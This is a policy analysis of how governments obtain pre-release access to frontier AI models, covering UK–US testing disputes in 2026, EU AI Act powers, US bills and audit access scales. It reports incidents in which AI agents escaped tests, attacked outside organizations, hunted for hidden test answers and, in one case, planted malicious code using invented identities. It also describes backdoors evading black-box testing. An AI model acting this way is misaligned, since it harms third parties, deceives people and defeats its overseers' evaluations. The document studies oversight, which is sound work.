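On November 2, 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the main AI companies to discuss testing. China had signed the summit's general declaration but did not take part in this session. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the outcome, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models. They agreed that testing should happen before and after deployment and shared an "ambition" to put this into practice.

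No company promised to hand over a model. The statement contains no deadline, no description of the copy that testers would receive and no consequence for a company that did not cooperate. A British press release nevertheless presented the session as a UK government success that ended companies' sole responsibility for judging whether their models were safe.

The wording favors testing by the developer's home government. Governments recognized that they had a role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Most of the leading developers at the session were American, so on a literal reading the US government had the first claim to test their models.

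Britain's claim rests on two weaker passages. In the first, governments kept the responsibility to protect their citizens when a model is deployed in their country, even if it was built elsewhere. In the second, they planned to share test results with countries where the model would be deployed, if they could do so safely. US officials who asked to test first in 2026 therefore broke no promise made at Bletchley, though withholding the results from Britain would have been harder to reconcile with the plan to share them.

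### The record from 2024 to summer 2026

The UK institute's first task was to have its tests ready for models due in 2024. But in April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not let the institute test models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Anthropic's Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very hard to carry out.

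A month later the AI Safety Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies. His evidence was one test of a frontier model before its deployment, and the institute did not name the model or its developer. That same month, the institute published its first detailed results, which came from models that were already public. Politico's account and Hogarth's can both be right, because one test shows that access was possible but not that companies routinely gave it.

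The first well-documented case came in June 2024, when Anthropic shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the UK institute before launching it. The institute tested the model and shared the results with its US counterpart under an agreement between the two, according to an Anthropic blog post quoted by MeriTalk. Anthropic had not yet signed its memorandum with the US institute, so the US government learned about the unreleased model from Britain. The two institutes jointly tested the upgraded Sonnet and o1 that autumn. In 2026, the White House wanted the US to test first instead.

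Companies still did not always give the UK institute access before release. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March. British lawmakers complained about how Google handled the release, but Google faced no legal penalty.

By summer 2026 British access was broad. *It was in the system card*, a post by the blogger onyxdigital, recounts that in July the institute published cyber results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts. On August 3 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Reuters reporter Paul Sandle that Britain had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had anything similar. The institute's published results make the claim of access plausible, though Narayan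 did not name the exceptions and, as a minister, had reason to present the arrangement favorably.

### Mythos 5.1 and the request from Washington

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to selected US organizations and Fable 5.1 to the public |
| Early September | The UK institute tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release |
| September 22 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
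| September 24 | Politico reports the US request |
| October 11 | The *Telegraph* reports that Washington has reversed it |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

The *Financial Times* first reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before launch, although comparable American organizations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before release. That claim is too strong if TIME was right about Gemini 2.5 Pro. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that it was the first time for an Anthropic model. That is also doubtful, because Anthropic released models in March 2024, before it had given the institute early access.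 Withholding Mythos 5.1 was still notable because Anthropic was regularly sharing models with the institute by 2026.

The institute lost the chance to test before launch and its access to Mythos 5.1, but it could still use some of the technology. Anthropic explains in its system card that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, like the previous pair, are one model with different safeguards. British testers could presumably use Fable 5.1 from September 1 like any other customer, but its safeguards would have blocked many of the hacking and biology tasks they most wanted to try, which Mythos 5.1 would have answered.

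Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. One possible reason is the July incident at the UK institute, in which AI agents acted against real people. According to eWeek, the testers recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, the model tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. Anthropic afterwards paused some of its external cyber evaluations. A company might well hesitate to send the institute its next model until the institute had improved its controls. But OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, and neither Anthropic nor the institute cited the incident as the reason.

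Pressure from the US government is a better-supported explanation. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let the US government test new models first. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

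Anthropic probably knew before September 1 what the administration wanted. Stan's account does not date the request, which could have come after Mythos 5.1's launch, but a senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the same office and the White House science office had also asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

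### The official reason

The senior official said the US should test first because the companies were American and because the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The June executive order has the same aim as the second reason, which is to give defenders a head start.

This is a good reason to delay giving a model to hundreds of foreign companies, but a weaker reason to delay giving it to a government institute that tests the model and tells the developer what it finds. There is some risk of theft, but British testers had handled unreleased American models since 2024, and the official did not allege that they had leaked one.

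Testing in sequence also has a drawback for the United States. If British testers have to wait, American officials may know less about a model when they decide how to respond to it. The two institutes use different tests, and the UK institute produced some of the most useful results in 2024. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the UK institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

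The official's statement that this had always been the policy is hard to check. British testers worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, and they used Mythos 5 in July while Anthropic still limited it to selected American organizations. Both facts are consistent with a US-first rule if American testers had already finished, but not with a rule that kept British testers out until a model's general release, which is how some reports described the September request.

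The difference affects how long British testers have before release. In the earlier example, a company plans to release a model to trusted partners on April 1 and to the public on May 1. If American and British testers both start on March 2, each has 60 days before public release. If the British must wait until the Americans have used their full 30 days, they start on April 1 and have 30 days. If the company skips the partners and releases the model to everyone on April 1, the British start on release day and get no early access, even though nobody has formally ended it.

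### Britain's response and the reversal

The British government avoided a public dispute. After the *Financial Times* story, the Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute was still working closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. It said of the risks of AI that "no country can tackle them alone". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

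Meanwhile, Narayan was privately lobbying American officials, according to the *Telegraph*. On October 11 the newspaper reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the UK institute unreleased models. Reuters relayed the story but received no immediate comment from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models Britain could test again, although the September reports had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

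It is unclear exactly what the US government gave up. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while the other reports describe a request, and none of them mentions a legal instrument. Reuters described the request as covering all sharing before release, whereas Politico had described it as lasting until US tests were complete. British testers may now be free to work alongside the Americans, or they may still have to wait for US tests to finish but be sure of access before public release.

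Later events suggest that access returned. On October 23 the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), its study of why Mythos 5 had misbehaved in July. Anthropic also published its own analysis of the incident. This shows that the two organizations were still in contact, but not that the institute had a new model.

The system card for Mythos 5.2 is better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* two days after the model's release, and the card includes a section called "UK AISI Testing". Tests reported so soon after release almost certainly took place before it. The section is in the chapter on alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so British testers were apparently looking at the kind of problem they had met in July. The section does not show how long they had the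 model or whether American testers went first.

The evidence for other releases is weaker. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the American request to cover the three models launched on September 22, and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. Neither company confirmed this to Kelly, so early British access to those models should stay "unknown". The institute's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are evidence of deep access, because the copy it tested had its cyber safeguards switched off, but they do not show when the access began.

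The Next Web suggested in September that the Mythos 5.1 decision would look like an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached the institute before release. On the available evidence, Opus 5.5 may not have reached the institute before release, but Mythos 5.2 did.

### How a third government can end access

The US government was not a party to Britain's arrangement with Anthropic, but it was able to interrupt the arrangement with just a request, without a legal order like the one in June.

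The request worked because Anthropic had reason to fear, after the export-control dispute, that a refusal would bring another letter from the American government. By complying, Anthropic lost some goodwill in London and some free testing. Britain could not punish Anthropic, because no British law required the company to share the model. Britain's only real remedy was to persuade the Americans.

Forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the report that Washington had relented, and Anthropic and OpenAI released at least three other models in that time. Even if a friendly government can restore access within weeks, a dangerous model may come out before it does.

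Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change had written that any British AI strategy that relied on the UK's testing institute for more than the next two years was "unserious", because Washington increasingly saw its lead in AI as a security asset. From that viewpoint, foreign institutes that depend on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal suggests that McBride was too pessimistic about the near future, but it does not refute the argument, since access returned only because Washington allowed it.

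The same weakness affects any country that relies on foreign developers. Even if Japan hired excellent testers and signed agreements with every American company, a White House request could still leave the testers with nothing to examine. Open-weight models, such as China's Kimi K3, are the main exception, because testers can examine them without anyone's permission.

Which government counts as the home government is sometimes unclear. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. British officials have more legal leverage over it than over Anthropic because they can regulate its offices and staff. American officials can put pressure on its parent company. A scenario in which the two governments give Google conflicting instructions about an unreleased model would be realistic.

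### Whether Britain should legislate

British governments have considered legislation since the institute began, but as of August 2026 its access was still voluntary. The Conservative government argued in 2024 that premature or very broad regulation could damage innovation. That policy drew criticism when the institute announced an office in San Francisco, and NBC Boston's *Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco* describes scrutiny of the country's "regulatory shortcomings". The Labour government that followed planned an AI bill aimed at the large models behind products like ChatGPT. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told technology executives that the bill would also turn the institute into an arm's-length government body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

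That plan combined two separate changes. A law making the institute an arm's-length body would give it more independence from ministers and make it harder for a later British government to close, but would not by itself oblige any company to supply a model. A duty to provide access would do that, and a government could create one without changing the institute's status.

In August 2026 Narayan told Sandle that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. The minister preferred to focus on outcomes rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". By October, after the dispute over Mythos 5.1, Narayan was preparing a speech arguing that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The measures reported in advance were amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would set stricter requirements for operators of critical infrastructure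 to report AI-related security breaches. Butcher mentions no plan to make developers hand over models before release.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Since 2024, companies have supplied some models late or not at all and faced no penalty, which supports at least part of this argument.

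The main argument against requiring access by law is economic. Britain wants AI investment and receives more of it than any other European country, but strict rules could persuade companies to invest or launch elsewhere. Companies might also provide only what the law required, which could be less than they now give voluntarily. A well-drafted law could cover internal documents and prototype safeguards, but it would be difficult to require a company's engineers to be helpful.

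Even a strict British law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. Parliament can most easily make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, and Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers. A law could still apply if it covered the underlying model, which Mythos 5.1 shared with Fable 5.1, because Fable 5.1 was on general release. Anthropic would then have had to choose between breaking British law, defying the White House and keeping Fable 5.1 out of Britain. If the White House had backed its request with an export license requirement, keeping Fable 5.1 out of Britain might have been the only lawful choice. A British legal duty would therefore protect access well against a reluctant company, but much less well against a determined American government.

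## Access required by law: the EU AI Act and bills before the US Congress

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand access to general-purpose AI models and to fine companies that refuse. American and British testers have never had this power. The Commission's power comes from the EU's 2024 AI Act and allows deeper access than any voluntary agreement whose terms are public. But by early December there was no public sign that the Commission had used it to examine a model, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies before release.

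### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. All these companies must document their models. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control over a model, according to a Commission press release reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The American executive order of June 2026 covers only cyber capabilities.

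The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and normally starts by requesting documents. Article 91, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, lets the Commission request the documents that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider risks a fine if it does not answer or if its answers are incomplete or misleading.

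*Article 92* of the Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a large-scale risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Its request for access must state the legal basis, reasons, deadline and fines for refusal. The Commission therefore needs a reason to test a model, and the Act does not require a test before every launch.

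The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, lists what access can include:

- an API, the interface through which software sends a model questions and receives answers
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define further
- the source code and the model's weights
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model

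Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have. Testers who held the weights could train a model to stop refusing requests, without having to ask the company for a version with reduced safeguards.

The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for its access, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test questions. It can also require the provider to stop logging what the testers do, if this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions in its logs and train its next model on them.

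The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, or has had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. This is sensible, but many people who know frontier models well have worked with the companies that build them, and the AI Office may need their help. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff.

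The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Faisal (2026) notes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. If the Commission sees an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the EU market, before it opens a formal case. American officials had to use export law to achieve a similar effect.

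### Whether the powers reach an unreleased model

Article 92 applies to general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition of that term excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2 separately excludes research, testing and development before that point. On a plain reading, the Commission cannot demand access to a model that its developer is still testing before release.

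In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, called the Act "product legislation" and saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce risks applies throughout a model's life, starting with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also considers the legal powers sufficient, but the restrictions and recalls Benifei mentioned apply to models already on the market.

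The Commission is probably right that companies have a duty to be careful during development, because a company can hardly assess the risks of a launch after the launch. But that duty does not automatically give officials a right to inspect the model at that stage. The Commission could enforce the duty later, by asking a company that has put a model on sale what it did during testing.

In the earlier example, a company's staff start using a model on January 15, 2027, partners receive it on April 1 and the public on May 1. If the Commission's powers cover a model's whole life, it could ask for access before January 15. If they begin when the model reaches the EU market, it must wait until then. Giving the model to a European partner on April 1 would probably count as reaching the market, since the Act covers free supply as well as sales. If all the partners were American, the Commission would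 have to wait until the public release on May 1.

Companies often make several products from one training run, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later versions that a provider builds from the same pre-training run as the same model. If Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was on sale in Europe, the Commission could therefore have argued that the research exemption no longer protected the more restricted Mythos 5.1, which shared its underlying model.

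The Act applies less clearly to models that a company keeps for its own use. An explanatory paragraph before the Act's articles exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it purely internally, the use is not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are not affected. It is debatable whether this exemption covers an unreleased model that writes the code for a company's public products.

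The Act gives officials some early warning. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, and it may learn this before training ends. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also promised a safety report on each of their most capable models at about the time it goes on the market. But the Act gives the AI Office no set period of access to a model before release, not even one of "up to 30 days".

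### The first test: OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were searching for the test's hidden answers, according to The Next Web. In separate tests, an Anthropic model reached the internet and attacked three outside organizations.

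Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on October 14 that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On October 9 the scientific panel had held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. That meeting could matter later because a warning from the panel is one of the grounds for evaluating a model.

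On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This was still the case on December 6. None of these reports mentions a demand for access to a model. If the replies are insufficient, Article 92 would allow the Commission to demand access next.

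The cases will probably depend on the research exemption, since both companies were testing when the incidents happened. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The argument may be easier to make against OpenAI. The administration had cleared GPT-5.6, the series to which Sol belongs, for a broad launch on July 8, and if Sol was on sale in Europe when it escaped, it had already reached the market. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental break-in well.

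OpenAI might also object that the July incident came before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. But the substantive rules had applied for a year by then, and the Commission could reply that any failure to assess risks properly had continued past that date. A court may have to decide this.

The incidents also show how much the AI Office depends on companies to tell it what happens inside them. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face break-in. But according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report on an incident in May, in which its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

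Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered access to its frontier model Mythos to ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission. The offer was voluntary and came before the AI Office had any power to compel access.

### China's assessment before public release

In China, Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) requires a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under rules from 2018, the company must submit its assessment report to the internet regulator and the police before the service goes online. The authorities therefore mainly receive a report on tests that the company has run or paid for. A technical standard from 2024 specifies some of these tests. For example, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions,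 and its model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.

Article 19 of China's *Interim Measures* also obliges providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical support. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. But the measures do not set a minimum number of days for officials to examine a model, and they exempt organizations that do not offer their model to the public in China. The 2024 tests mostly cover content, such as political speech, discrimination and privacy, not whether a model can hack a power station. Chinese law thus requires review before release, which EU law may not, but the review covers different dangers and relies heavily on the company's own tests.

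### What the American bills would require

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring developers to show the government a frontier model. Four proposals would change this, and they differ in who examines a model and when.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to provide, on request, material such as code, training data, weights and details of the model's design. A developer that refused could not lawfully deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

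Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It concerns catastrophic risks, which the bill's text defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A yearly audit is a poor substitute for access before release, because a company can release several models between audits.

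Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two other proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy wrote the draft, following an outline they released on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is its only Republican backer. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

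| Proposal | Who examines the model | When | What follows refusal or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal (2025) | Energy Department program, with weights and code on request | Before deployment | No lawful deployment; at least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Under an evaluation program that the regulator would set up | Government can block a dangerous model |
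| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Before release | No approval, so no lawful release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or external deployment | Commerce secretary can block release |

Only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the SAFE draft would clearly give government staff direct access to a model. Under the other two, officials might see an outside organization's findings without using the model themselves. Those findings could still be valuable, but a government that receives only reports can't try a new kind of attack on the model when it learns of one.

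As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the FRONTIER Act lets the regulator block dangerous models, but a developer that kept evaluators out would leave the regulator with little evidence of danger. This power would be much stronger if the regulator could also block a model because its developer refused testing. The MONITOR Act avoids the problem because a developer needs approval first, so refusing to be tested achieves nothing.

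Of these measures, the SAFE draft would require the earliest testing. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. The June executive order does not require this, and the EU's Act probably does not either. In the example above, the evaluators would start before January 15. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's testing center limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

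At least one developer, Anthropic, has circulated a milder alternative bill to lawmakers. Politico published a leaked draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and wrote that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

### Trade secrets, constitutional limits and delay

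Weights and training methods are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and every additional copy is another target for thieves. The EU requires outside experts to keep what they see secret and maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. A provider can object to an expert who lacks independence. These rules reduce the risk of careless disclosure, but they can't guarantee that a foreign intelligence service won't break in. Testing on the company's own computers may protect these secrets better. The EU's rules allow this, and the SAFE draft's evaluators would already be inside the company.

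In the United States, a developer could also challenge a demand for access under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches of businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotel owners could not get a neutral review before facing punishment. Congress could meet this objection by letting developers challenge a demand before any penalty applied, though this would cause some delay. Courts also allow freer inspection in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun sales, but it is uncertain whether they would treat AI as one of them.

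The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, which can include trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker generally had no claim to compensation for data it submitted to get permission to sell its product, if it knew in advance how the government could use the data. That reasoning fits a bill that makes access a condition of release. It fits the SAFE draft's tests before internal use less well, because a company that uses a model only internally is not asking for permission to sell anything. Requiring access at that stage, when it is most useful, may therefore be hardest to defend in court.

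Of the objections, delay affects developers most directly. Under the MONITOR Act, a company with a finished product could wait months for an understaffed regulator to permit its release. Evaluators working inside the company could run many of their tests during development, leaving less to do at the end. This would require far more skilled staff than the federal testing center can pay for with its current budget.

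Legislation is also slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately. The EU began enforcing its Act's rules on models about two years after passing it. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in less than six months.

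### What a legal duty adds, and what it may cost

A legal duty matters most when a company would prefer not to cooperate. Google gave the UK institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release, and British lawmakers could only complain. A coalition of advocacy groups made a similar point in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)). The coalition wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and called for mandatory, independent audits of models before both internal and external use.

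Because the terms are set in law, anyone can also read which kinds of access the Commission may demand, while the American framework of August 2026 is still secret. A company cannot end its duty just by giving notice. It would have to take its models off the EU market, get the law changed or win in court. But the Commission can choose not to use its power, so a binding duty does not mean that officials are examining the company's models.

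Companies are likely to be less candid with testers when their answers could lead to fines. OpenAI was very open with British testers in 2025, and the UK institute could not fine the company for anything they learned. If the same conversations could lead to a fine of 3% of turnover, the company's lawyers would want to attend, and engineers might volunteer fewer weaknesses. The European Commission's procedure gives companies another reason for caution. Once the Commission opens a case, it may share documents that someone supplied voluntarily with the company under investigation or its outside advisers, subject to protections for business secrets.

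There is little evidence yet of how large this drawback is. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents that it found insufficient. This might mean that companies tell a regulator less than they tell a tester, or equally that a regulator needs proof of compliance, which documents written for another purpose do not provide.

Enforcement is also slower than informal repair. In 2025 OpenAI fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI reporting them. Almost five months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still deciding whether to open a case. CAISI wanted a repair, while the Commission has to establish whether a company broke the law and must give the company a chance to reply.

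A government could keep both voluntary and compelled access by having one body test models in confidence and help fix them, and another compel access when a company refused. Testers could then promise that ordinary findings would not be used as evidence for a fine, though they would need an exception for serious danger. The SAFE draft partly combines the two roles, because the testing center that has worked with companies voluntarily since 2024 would also gain the power to restrict them.

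## Existing scales of access, and how published scenarios treat it

"Access" to a model, in a law or an agreement, can mean anything from sending it questions to holding its weights. Researchers who study AI auditing, in which outsiders check a developer's models and practices, have developed scales that distinguish these levels of access. They mostly had private auditors in mind, but government testers face the same technical limits. Scenario writers have usually described access less precisely, even where their plots depend on it.

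### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took three terms from software testing and added two of their own:

- Black-box access lets a tester send the model inputs and study its outputs.
- Grey-box access also shows some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word.
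- White-box access shows everything: the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and the gradients, which indicate how a small change in one number would affect the output. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples.
- De facto white-box access lets a tester run all these analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights.
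- Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as code, training data and the developer's own test results.

A black-box tester can prove that a model has a flaw by finding an input that triggers it, but it is nearly impossible to prove that the model has none, because there are too many possible inputs to test. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and thousands of test questions may never include that phrase. A black-box tester also can't examine the filters separately from the model. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

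With white-box access, testers can use gradients to search for harmful inputs instead of guessing. They can fine-tune the model to see whether an ability that safety training suppressed comes back, which matters if someone might steal the weights. They can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. For example, black-box tests of whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users can only supply examples in which it did or didn't. Finding no information about the user's politics in the model's activations is stronger evidence that it won't change its answers this way.

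Casper and colleagues acknowledge that tools for interpreting activations are imperfect and that nobody could yet analyze a large model thoroughly. Black-box testers can also benefit from white-box work. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on an open model, then found that the attacks worked on the closed models too.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how the system behaves in practice, and they carry less risk than deeper access. This position conflicts less with Casper's than the title of Casper's paper suggests, since black-box access can be necessary but still insufficient. How much more access a government needs depends on the danger it is testing for. A hacking test mainly requires a model that does not refuse, while a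 search for backdoors or hidden aims gives much weaker results without access to the model's internals.

### Access levels for testing dangerous capabilities

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades model access, information about the model and testing time, and combines the three into Access Levels 1 to 3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

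| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries; copies from different stages of training; versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; switching filters on and off | Unfiltered fine-tuning; control over how the model picks words; log-probabilities; filter responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to filters |
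| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; included dual-use topics; intended behavior; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents; how staff selected data and protected safety |
| Deployment | Standing instructions; tools and permissions | Connections to tools and data; run-time settings | Design of the agent software |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the tests, including conflicting results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
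| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data; staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |

Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and log-probabilities are those probabilities on a logarithmic scale. A loss function is the formula that training tries to minimize. Seeing probabilities can save a tester a lot of work. If a model would give a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time, a black-box tester who asks ten times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, whereas a tester with log-probabilities can read off the 1%.

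Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large gains in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the decision to release depends on the test. In January 2026, they thought companies could clearly provide AL2. As far as they knew, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The 20 business days come from the EU's Code of Practice, which treats that period as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies have often given less. UK AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Even if Anthropic had provided every tool in AL2, the test would have been too short for AL1. A single level can hide a mixed result, so a coder should grade each row separately.

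The American window of "up to 30 days" only just meets the European figure. In the earlier example, officials receive a model on March 2, 2027, and trusted partners receive it on April 1. That gives officials 22 business days, or 17 if the company delivers the model a week late.

### Assurance levels for whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. Higher levels also require more access.

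| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
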